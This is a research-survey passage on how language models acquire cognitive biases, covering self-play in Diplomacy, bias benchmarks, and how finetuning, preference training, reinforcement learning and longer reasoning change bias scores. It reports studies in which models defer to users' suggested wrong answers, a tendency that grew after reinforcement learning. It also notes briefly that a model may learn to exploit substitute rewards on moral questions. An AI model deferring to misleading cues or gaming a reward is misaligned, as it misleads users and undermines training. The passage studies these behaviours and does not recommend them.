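Language models can also acquire errors that people don't make, even though they learn from human text. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues trace such errors to the task of predicting the next word. They predict that the probability of an answer will affect a model's accuracy even when a fixed rule determines the answer, as in forming an acronym from a list of words. They expect the probability of the question to matter too, but less.

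A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the first letters of the words spell a rare string that differs by one letter from a common word. The model's processing of the list makes the correct string 100 times as likely as the common word, but the common word is 1,000 times as frequent in text. If the model multiplies these odds together, the wrong answer becomes 10 times as likely as the right one. A person copying down the first letters doesn't need to consider how common the result is.

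An error of this kind depends on human text but isn't a human bias. The model makes it because of which words the writers used most often, even if the writers didn't make the same mistake.

Reinforcement learning could reduce these errors where a program can check the answer, as it can with acronyms. KataGo can misjudge rare positions because training seldom corrects its judgement of them. McCoy and colleagues attribute language models' errors on rare answers to training on text, which teaches the models to assign those answers low probability. Removing human text would remove that cause of error, but rare cases would still get little correction in training.

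### Where self-play alone falls short

A self-taught system can also fail by learning a good way of behaving that doesn't work with anyone else. The board game Diplomacy is an example. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and give their orders simultaneously. One player's unit can support another's attack, but only if the support order matches the attack exactly. In the no-press version the players can't talk, so they can cooperate only through their moves.

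In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained a program called DORA by self-play without any human data. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, it scored 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. In the seven-player game, the researchers put one copy of a program among six copies of another. If all seven players are equally good, each should score about 14.3%.

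| Single player | Six opponents | Single player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, trained on human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Program with a human start and further self-play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Program with a human start and further self-play | DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot does far worse among DORAs than DORA does among SearchBots, so DORA isn't simply a weak player. Each program plays well with others that share its conventions. The two DORA runs also do badly with each other, so the problem isn't specific to human conventions. AlphaZero's training runs likewise settled on different replies in the Ruy Lopez, but the difference did almost no harm. These seven-player tests used programs trained on human games in place of people, so they are only indirect evidence of how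 DORA would do with human players.

#### Why two-player zero-sum games are the favourable case

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Let *u*(*x*, *y*) be the first player's average result when the first player uses strategy *x* and the second uses *y*. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Suppose that two separate training processes find two different equilibria, (*x*₁, *y*₁) and (*x*₂, *y*₂), and that *x*₁ then meets *y*₂. The result satisfies

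*u*(*x*₁, *y*₁) ≤ *u*(*x*₁, *y*₂) ≤ *u*(*x*₂, *y*₂)

The first inequality holds because no strategy gives *x*₁ a lower result than *y*₁ does. The second holds because no strategy does better against *y*₂ than *x*₂ does. The same argument for *x*₂ against *y*₁ gives the reverse order, so all these results are equal. A player who has learned one equilibrium therefore does no worse against a player who has learned another. *x*₁ guarantees at least *u*(*x*₁, *y*₁) against any opponent, including one who plays in a way the player has never seen.

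This guarantee doesn't hold in cooperative games. Suppose two allies each choose to attack from the north or the south, and each scores 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. Either matching choice is an equilibrium. But a player that has learned to attack from the north scores 0 with an ally that has learned to attack from the south, however well each has mastered its own convention.

The guarantee also requires an exact equilibrium, which practical self-play doesn't reach in large games. KataGo's weakness is one sign of this, and DORA's is another. Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program specifically to exploit DORA in two-player Diplomacy, and it won 90.5% of its games. Self-play suits chess and Go because good play in them doesn't depend on shared conventions, but a program can still have blind spots in either game.

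#### What human data is for

The following year, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, brought human data back. They trained a policy **τ** to imitate human players and then had each player in their program's planning maximise

expected result − λ KL(**π**, **τ**)

where **π** is the player's own policy. The penalty has the same form as the one that keeps a language model near its starting point. A large λ produces human-like play and a small one concentrates on winning. The program draws λ from a range of values to model the other players, then uses a low value for its own moves.

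The researchers entered two versions in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one version and six people, all playing anonymously. The two versions had the two highest average scores among participants who had played more than two games, and ranked first and third by Elo rating.

Bakhtin and colleagues report that self-play drifted away from conventions that work with people even when it started from human play, so they kept the penalty throughout. This is evidence that the influence of a human starting point does not always persist. Removing human influence altogether can also lose useful conventions, since a penalty that preserves human biases can preserve those conventions too.

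AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the computer game StarCraft II, used human data for a different purpose. It started by learning from human games and was also penalized for departing from human play. When DeepMind tested training without the human data, the program was much weaker. Two-player StarCraft II matches are zero-sum, so mismatched conventions are unlikely to be the reason. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that such penalties usually help a program learn from fewer games and find good actions.

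A better method of exploration can sometimes replace human data used in this way. In one Diplomacy position that Bakhtin and colleagues describe, only two actions can dislodge an important unit, and random sampling finds either of them about once in a million tries. DORA generates candidates by changing a few neighbouring orders in actions that already look good. It beat top players of the two-player game without human examples.

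Exploration can't replace human data where success depends on which convention other people happen to use. Bakhtin and colleagues give language as the clearest case, since a system that learned to communicate by talking only with copies of itself would almost certainly not arrive at English. A language model first trained on human text already knows English, but it can still drift from human conventions to a lesser degree, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did when it mixed English and Chinese.

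## What tests of cognitive bias in language models show

Most tests of cognitive bias give a language model two versions of a question that differ only in a detail that shouldn't affect the answer. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) gives an example for anchoring. One version asks the model what percentage to allocate for a certain purpose, and the other first asks whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. If the model chooses a higher percentage in the second version, the 74% figure has biased its answer.

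The example comes from a benchmark by Malberg and colleagues (2024) that covers 30 biases. The model chooses one of *n* numbered options, and Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, defines the score as

*s* = *k*(μ_T − μ_C) / (*n* − 1)

μ_C is the model's average choice in the plain version and μ_T its average choice in the version with the extra detail. The factor *k* is +1 or −1, so that a positive score always means a shift in the direction people shift. If the average choice on an 11-point scale rises from option 5 to option 6.6, the score is 0.16. A score of 0 means that the detail made no difference.

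This kind of test checks whether two of the model's answers match when they should, so the questions don't need a correct answer. Other tests, such as those on probability, compare the model's answer with a correct one that anyone can calculate.

### Where the biases come from

Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, name three sources of cognitive bias in language models: the human text used in pretraining, the design of the network, and later training on ratings from biased people. The design can cause bias because the model processes text from left to right, so earlier words affect how it processes later ones but not the reverse. This can lead it to favour an option because of its position in a list.

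Itzhak and colleagues tried to separate the effect of pretraining from that of instruction finetuning, the stage in which a model learns from examples of instructions and good answers. They needed two open models whose biases developed differently, and chose OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and T5, an older model from Google:

| Bias | OLMo before finetuning | OLMo after | T5 before finetuning | T5 after |
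|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

The certainty effect is a preference for sure outcomes beyond what their value justifies. Belief bias means judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows. The experiment then had four steps:

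1. The researchers finetuned each base model on its own instruction data three times, changing only the random seed, to see how much the scores vary by chance.
2. They swapped the data. OLMo learned from T5's collection of more than 1,000 language tasks, and T5 learned from OLMo's collection of dialogues, again with three seeds each. This gave 12 models in all.
3. They measured 32 biases in every model and treated the 32 scores as the model's bias profile.
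4. They grouped the profiles once by base model and once by instruction data, and checked which grouping put similar profiles together.

Chance considerably affected the bias scores. Even when averaged over three random seeds, they correlated at only 0.49 (OLMo) and 0.59 (T5) with the scores of the original finetuned models. A single finetuning run is therefore unreliable evidence of how biased a training method makes a model.

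Itzhak and colleagues compared the two groupings using the silhouette score, among other measures. If *a* is a model's average distance from the other profiles in its group and *b* its average distance from the other group, the score is (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*), averaged over all models. It is near 0 if models are about as close to the other group as to their own, and near 1 if the groups are tight and far apart. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, by instruction data 0.028, and at random 0.014. For the certainty effect and belief bias on valid arguments, most models built on OLMo kept their negative bias scores and most built on T5 kept their positive ones, whichever instruction data they were trained on. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had finetuned.

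Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining. The base model clearly mattered more than the instruction data, but the score of 0.104 is low, meaning that profiles with different base models were only about 12% further apart than profiles with the same one. T5 and OLMo also differ in architecture, so the experiment can't separate the effects of pretraining data from those of architecture.

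Another difficulty is that neither base model in the table showed much of these three biases before finetuning. Itzhak and colleagues assume that pretraining creates a hidden bias and finetuning brings it out. The results fit this assumption, but they could also mean that the base models simply respond differently to the same finetuning. The experiment included no reinforcement learning, so it did not test whether a reward could remove biases that come from pretraining.

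### What later training adds and removes

Early studies disagreed about the effect of later training. Kraishan recounts that Hagendorff and colleagues (2023) found that the intuitive errors of earlier GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT, whereas *Instructed to Bias* (2024), by Itzhak and others, found that instruction finetuning can introduce biases the base model lacked. Commercial models usually differ from their predecessors in several ways, so comparing them can't show which training stage changed the biases. Open models with published checkpoints (versions saved between training stages) allow a better test.

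In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) used such checkpoints to study how models respond to misleading cues in multiple-choice questions. The cue can be a user's remark that the answer is probably B, an invented reply presented as the model's own, an irrelevant detail about a wrong option, or an example that gives the same question a wrong answer. People also tend to defer to suggestions and stick to their earlier answers.

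Most base models already followed these cues when the question came as plain text. In chat format, four of six base models rarely answered correctly, so they had few correct answers to change. Later training therefore appeared to add the bias in four models, but in three of them the increase disappeared or reversed when the questions were in plain text. Finetuning a base model on about 200 ordinary assistant dialogues that contained no misleading cues made it follow cues in chat format as often as the fully finetuned model. Developers can therefore activate this bias without any training data that encourages it.

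Gupta and colleagues also compared models immediately before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They used Tulu-3, which starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, and OLMo-2, in five sizes altogether. Just before the reinforcement learning, both had gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. The researchers measured how much a cue raised the probability of the wrong option, so a rise from 5% to 25% is an effect of 0.20.

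Cues became more effective after reinforcement learning in 12 of 13 comparisons, and 11 of these increases were statistically significant. The test questions included arithmetic problems, whose answers a program can check. To find the cause, Gupta and colleagues took checkpoints of two models from before and after reinforcement learning. They ran each checkpoint with the attention patterns of the same model's other checkpoint in six middle layers. Attention patterns determine which parts of the text the network draws on. When the cue was a suggested answer, the swap moved its effect 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. Reinforcement learning seems to have strengthened a mechanism that the base model already had.

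This result counts against the view that verifiable rewards gradually remove human biases. Rewarding correct answers discourages a model from following cues only if some cues in the training problems are misleading. One possible explanation for the result is that the information in a problem is usually relevant, so learning to use more of it could earn the model more reward but also make it more easily misled by false hints.

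The effect also depends on the training recipe. Meta's assistant, built on the same Llama base as Tulu-3, was considerably less susceptible than the final Tulu-3 model. Reinforcement learning made no difference in the 70-billion-parameter model, but it had changed that model's weights only 1/45 as much as the smaller model's.

#### Habits of choice

A different kind of bias also grew during training. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, asked models to make arbitrary choices, 30 times each. Asked for a random popular butterfly, one version of OLMo-3 chose the monarch every time. It still chose the monarch 93% of the time in other settings, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation. Asked for a random number, it said 42 73% of the time, but only 13% of the time in other settings. Vo and colleagues call the first bias deep and the second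 shallow.

They put 4,442 such questions to OLMo-3-7B after each stage of its training. The share with a strongly repeated answer was 17.8% after pretraining, 35.8% after instruction finetuning, 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Across these stages, deep biases rose only from 9.8% to 12.6%, while shallow ones rose from 8.0% to 38.9%.

These figures give some support to both sides of the dispute. The preferences that hold across settings came mostly from pretraining and survived all later training, as those who stress the human starting point would expect. But most of the bias in the final model was not there at the start. Among newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated itself on 77.7% of the questions and GPT-5.6 Sol on 54.5%, so the habit isn't limited to small open models. However, choosing the monarch is not the usual kind of cognitive bias, and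 many people would probably choose it too.

#### What preference rewards add

Song and colleagues list biased raters as one cause of cognitive bias. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that preference rewards carry over biases linked to the raters' demographic background, and that nothing corrects them.

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) compares two versions of OLMo that went through the same training stages with different data. In the chat version, a preference for harmless options stayed flat through pretraining and instruction finetuning, then jumped at DPO, where the training pairs ranked chat answers. In the reasoning version, the DPO pairs contrasted a strong reasoner's work with a weak one's, and the preference hardly changed at any stage. The preference seems to come from the content of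 the pairs rather than from DPO itself.

This makes it plausible that raters could pass on other preferences in the same way. But developers want harmlessness, and the study does not compare the model with its raters. To show that raters pass on anchoring, researchers would have to measure anchoring in a group of raters, train one model on their ratings and another on less anchored ratings, and compare the two models.

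### Whether longer reasoning helps

Psychologists often attribute biases such as anchoring to fast, intuitive judgement, which slower deliberation can correct. If models work similarly, they should become less biased when they reason longer before answering. Kraishan tested this prediction on seven models from four families, using 30 questions from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, five for each of six biases. Each reasoning model had a counterpart that answered directly. Kraishan set reasoning limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens and collected 12,350 answers.

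The limits were a poor measure of how long the models reasoned. Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 437 tokens at the lowest positive limit and 620 at the highest. GPT-5.1 used 116 to 118 at all three, and DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the 1,024 limit in 79% of its answers. Kraishan therefore compared each model's bias with the number of tokens it actually used.

The reasoning model was more biased on average in all four families. The difference was largest for GPT-5.1, whose scores, ignoring their sign, averaged 0.299 with reasoning and 0.243 without. Across the four families, the difference was +0.031, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.010 to +0.074. Reasoning may therefore have had no effect, and any benefit was probably small, since a reduction of 0.010 is only 4% of a typical score of about 0.26. No model's bias fell reliably as it used more tokens.

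All seven models showed anchoring, with an average score of +0.163. Asking the models to restate every number in the question before answering lowered anchoring on all five items, but only by 0.015 on average, which could be chance with so few items. The study also can't rule out an effect of much longer reasoning, because no model averaged more than about 3,400 tokens on any question. None of the seven is among the leading models of 2026.

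Other studies found that reasoning models resist some biases. Knipper and colleagues (2025), as described by Kraishan, tested eight biases and found that two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, were more resistant to framing but showed no comparable improvement on the others. In framing, the same facts lead to different choices when presented as gains or as losses. The evidence on anchoring is mixed. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites two studies in which reasoning models anchored less, and a third in which stronger GPT models kept anchoring even when told to ignore the anchor.

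#### Choices between gambles

Reasoning models show their clearest advantage in choices between gambles. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) had 20 models and 360 people choose between two options with stated payoffs and probabilities, such as a 70% chance of $100. They varied the order of the options and whether the outcomes were described as gains or losses. They also compared every participant with an ideal player who always takes the option with the higher average payoff.

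Among the leading commercial models in the study, reasoning models' choices had a correlation of at least 0.86 with the ideal player's, while conversational models' choices had a correlation below 0.5. Order and framing hardly affected the reasoning models, but the conversational models were even more sensitive to framing than people were.

Both this study and Kraishan's tested GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, so the different results probably come from the tasks. A model can calculate the average payoff of a gamble, and the result is the same whether the gamble is described in terms of gains or losses. Kraishan's questions describe a manager's situation and require a judgement on a scale, which gives a model less to calculate.

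Ge and colleagues attribute the advantage to training in mathematical reasoning, because open models trained this way made more rational choices than their conversational counterparts. Most models came closer to the ideal player when they gave a one-sentence explanation, but a longer mathematical explanation often moved them away again.

The researchers also tested open models after each training stage and found no systematic effect of either DPO or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They suggest that the two kinds of model may diverge earlier, when they learn from different examples. If so, the reasoning models became more rational mainly by imitating worked solutions, rather than through reward. That would weaken the argument that imitation preserves human biases and experience removes them. However, the study used only three basic pairs of gambles, a narrow basis for a general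 conclusion about training.

### Agents that can search for evidence

A model with a search tool can gather new evidence as well as think about what it has, so it has more chances to correct a bad start. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested ten models, including several from 2026. They generated 1,000 small fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 short documents, so that the models could not rely on remembered facts.

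They ran three kinds of test. For anchoring, the first page of search results listed either a document supporting the wrong answer or one supporting the right answer first. For sunk cost, the tendency to continue with something because of the effort already spent, the model's history contained either ten steps of fruitless search or a neutral history of the same length. For confirmation bias, the user either suggested a wrong hypothesis or suggested nothing. The table gives the harm in percentage points:

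| Model | Anchoring: more wrong answers | Sunk cost: fewer changes of strategy | Confirmation: loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 8.0 | −2.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 15.0 | −2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | 3.6 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 5.0 | 42.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.0 | 21.5 |

No model was the least biased in all three tests. A wrong hypothesis did not lower Opus 5's accuracy (the negative figure means accuracy rose slightly), but Opus 5 had the largest sunk-cost effect of the five models. An average over several biases would hide such differences.

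The anchoring effect seems to depend on the search. When Xiao and Yu gave the ten models all the evidence in full at the start, its order had no detectable effect on nine of them. But that task was easier in other ways, because agents in the search version had only three tool calls and had to choose which documents to open.

Models also went wrong at different points. Opus 5 never gave the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it saw the wrong document listed first but opened the right one. When it didn't open the right one, it gave the wrong answer 43% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol almost always opened the right document and still gave the wrong answer in 69% of those trials. Teaching an agent to read more would therefore help Opus 5 more than GPT-5.6 Sol. When Xiao and Yu instructed models to look for opposing evidence, the models sometimes opened more of it and became less accurate.

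The sunk-cost result may have a different cause from the human bias. People are thought to persist partly because they feel responsible for the earlier decision, but the models showed no detectable difference in behavior when the history described the fruitless work as someone else's rather than their own. They may simply have followed the pattern of the preceding steps.

### Biases with and without a checkable answer

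If rewards remove only the errors they penalise, models should improve most on biases that cause errors a program can detect. Neglect of base rates is one such bias. Suppose 10% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. Of 1,000 people, 90 who are ill and 90 who are healthy will test positive, so a positive result means a 50% chance of disease. People often overlook how rare the disease is and give a much higher figure.

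Jhang used problems of this kind in a study whose main stage covered six model configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In later experiments, models that worked through a short calculation came close to the lowest possible error. But when Jhang asked for several candidate answers with a weight for each, instead of the candidates alone, the average error rose by 2.75 percentage points. In a separate framing task, the same request widened the gap between the two wordings by 3.88 points. Jhang concludes that context can still influence a model whose arithmetic is nearly perfect.

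Answers can also be checked for the conjunction fallacy, because two things together can't be more probable than either one alone. In one of Jhang's questions, Tomasz spends his weekends watching birds, and the model estimates how likely he is to both drive a lorry for a living and belong to a birdwatching club. The estimate must not exceed the probability that he drives a lorry. Jhang cites Imannezhad and colleagues (2026), who found that GPT-5 broke the rule in 18.8% of its judgements and people broke it in 58.5% of theirs.

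Whether framing is a checkable bias depends on the question. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) tested GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 on choices between options of equal value. Both models showed framing effects in verbal scenarios but were indifferent between the options in every trial when the problem was purely mathematical. GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, so this indifference didn't require long deliberation. The models could do the calculation but apparently didn't apply it in the verbal scenarios.

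Mathematical ability therefore transfers to other problems that a model treats as calculations, such as the gambles Ge and colleagues used. It is doubtful that it transfers further, since Kraishan found that reasoning did not help with managerial judgements.

There is less evidence on moral questions. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* notes that ethical deliberation has no known answer to check a response against, so any reward is a substitute that a model may learn to exploit. Song and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models gave contradictory ethical judgements when a question was slightly reworded or asked in another language. These results concern older models, and they don't show whether training on problems with checkable answers makes moral judgements more consistent.

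A program could, however, check consistency even where it can't check correctness. It could give a model both versions of a moral question and reward it for answering them alike. Training would then penalise framing effects. But a model could also earn the reward by always choosing the middle option, or by showing the same prejudice both times.

Position bias, a preference for an option because of where it appears, is the simplest bias to check this way, because the developer only has to reorder the list. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, found that three older models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, chose the first option in 77% to 79% of opinion questions, when chance would give about 37%. Prompts that warned against the bias made choices much less dependent on position, but similar warnings about biases of judgement, such as anchoring, slightly lowered accuracy. Unlike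 an instruction to disregard the order, which specifies exactly what to ignore, a warning about unreliable mental shortcuts doesn't specify the right judgement.

### How bias tests can mislead

#### Familiar questions

The classic experiments appear in many books and articles, often with an explanation of the error. A model may answer their questions correctly because it has memorized the explanation, or incorrectly because it has memorized the usual human answer. The best-known conjunction problem describes a woman named Linda who seems more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Jhang cites a study in which models made fewer errors on a modified version of this problem after the researchers disguised its telltale words.

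New questions reduce this problem. Xiao and Yu invented their worlds, Ge and colleagues altered the classic gambles, and Jhang wrote new descriptions of people. But Kraishan's questions came from a benchmark that had been public since 2024, so they may have been in the training data of some of the models. The studies led by Itzhak, Kraishan and Huang all used that benchmark, at least in part, so any flaw in its questions would affect all three.

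#### Disputed standards

Researchers don't always agree on what an unbiased answer is. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026), for example, tests nine biases and mostly defines the correct answer as the one that maximises expected value. Under this rule, a 70% chance of $100 is worth $70, so it is better than a certain $65.

But a person who takes the $65 isn't necessarily making a mistake, because an extra dollar is usually worth less to people the more money they have. If the value of an amount is its square root, the gamble is worth 0.7 × √100 = 7 and the certain sum is worth √65, or about 8.1. A model that chooses the gamble every time has come closer to one standard of rationality, but it may give poor advice to someone who can't afford to lose. Framing tests avoid this dispute because no way of valuing money justifies a different choice when only the wording has changed.

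An anchor can also contain information. A manager who hears "more than 74%?" might reasonably infer that 74% is a normal figure. Jhang therefore presents the same numbers in two ways, as the output of a random-number generator and as a figure from a reliable source, and measures the pull of each with

anchoring index = ln(estimate after high anchor / estimate after low anchor) / ln(high anchor / low anchor)

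If the anchors are 150 and 67 and the estimates are 110 and 95, the index is about 0.18, so the estimates differ by 18% of the distance between the anchors on a logarithmic scale. A high index is a bias when the anchors are random numbers, but it may be reasonable when they come from a reliable source, unless the model already knows the answer. The same doubt applies to Gupta and colleagues' cues, since a user who suggests an answer is often right outside the experiment.

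#### Errors in the other direction

A test that looks only for human errors can miss others of the same size. Four of Kraishan's six biases ran against the human direction in all seven models:

| Bias | Average score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | Human direction, reliable |
| Framing | −0.336 | Opposite direction, reliable |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | Opposite in all seven models, but items vary widely |
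| Confirmation | −0.139 | Opposite in all seven models, not reliable across items |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | Opposite in all seven models, not reliable across items |
| Availability | −0.035 | No clear effect |

Wording shifted these models' choices by a third of the scale, but not in the way it shifts people's, so a researcher who tested only for the human framing bias would find none. If later training moves a model from +0.3 to −0.3, the human bias is gone but the model is just as sensitive to wording as before.

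A negative score is not always an error, though. Kraishan points out that a player who maximises expected value would also score negative on the loss-aversion questions. These five questions make up a sixth of the test but account for about a third of the average size of the scores. The comparison between reasoning and non-reasoning models may therefore have counted some sound calculation as bias, and reasoning could have led to more such calculation.

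Kraishan suggests that preference training may have pushed the models past neutrality, because it rewards answers that sound rational. Running the same questions on open checkpoints from before and after DPO would test this. If the explanation is right, the scores should be near zero or in the human direction before DPO and negative after it.
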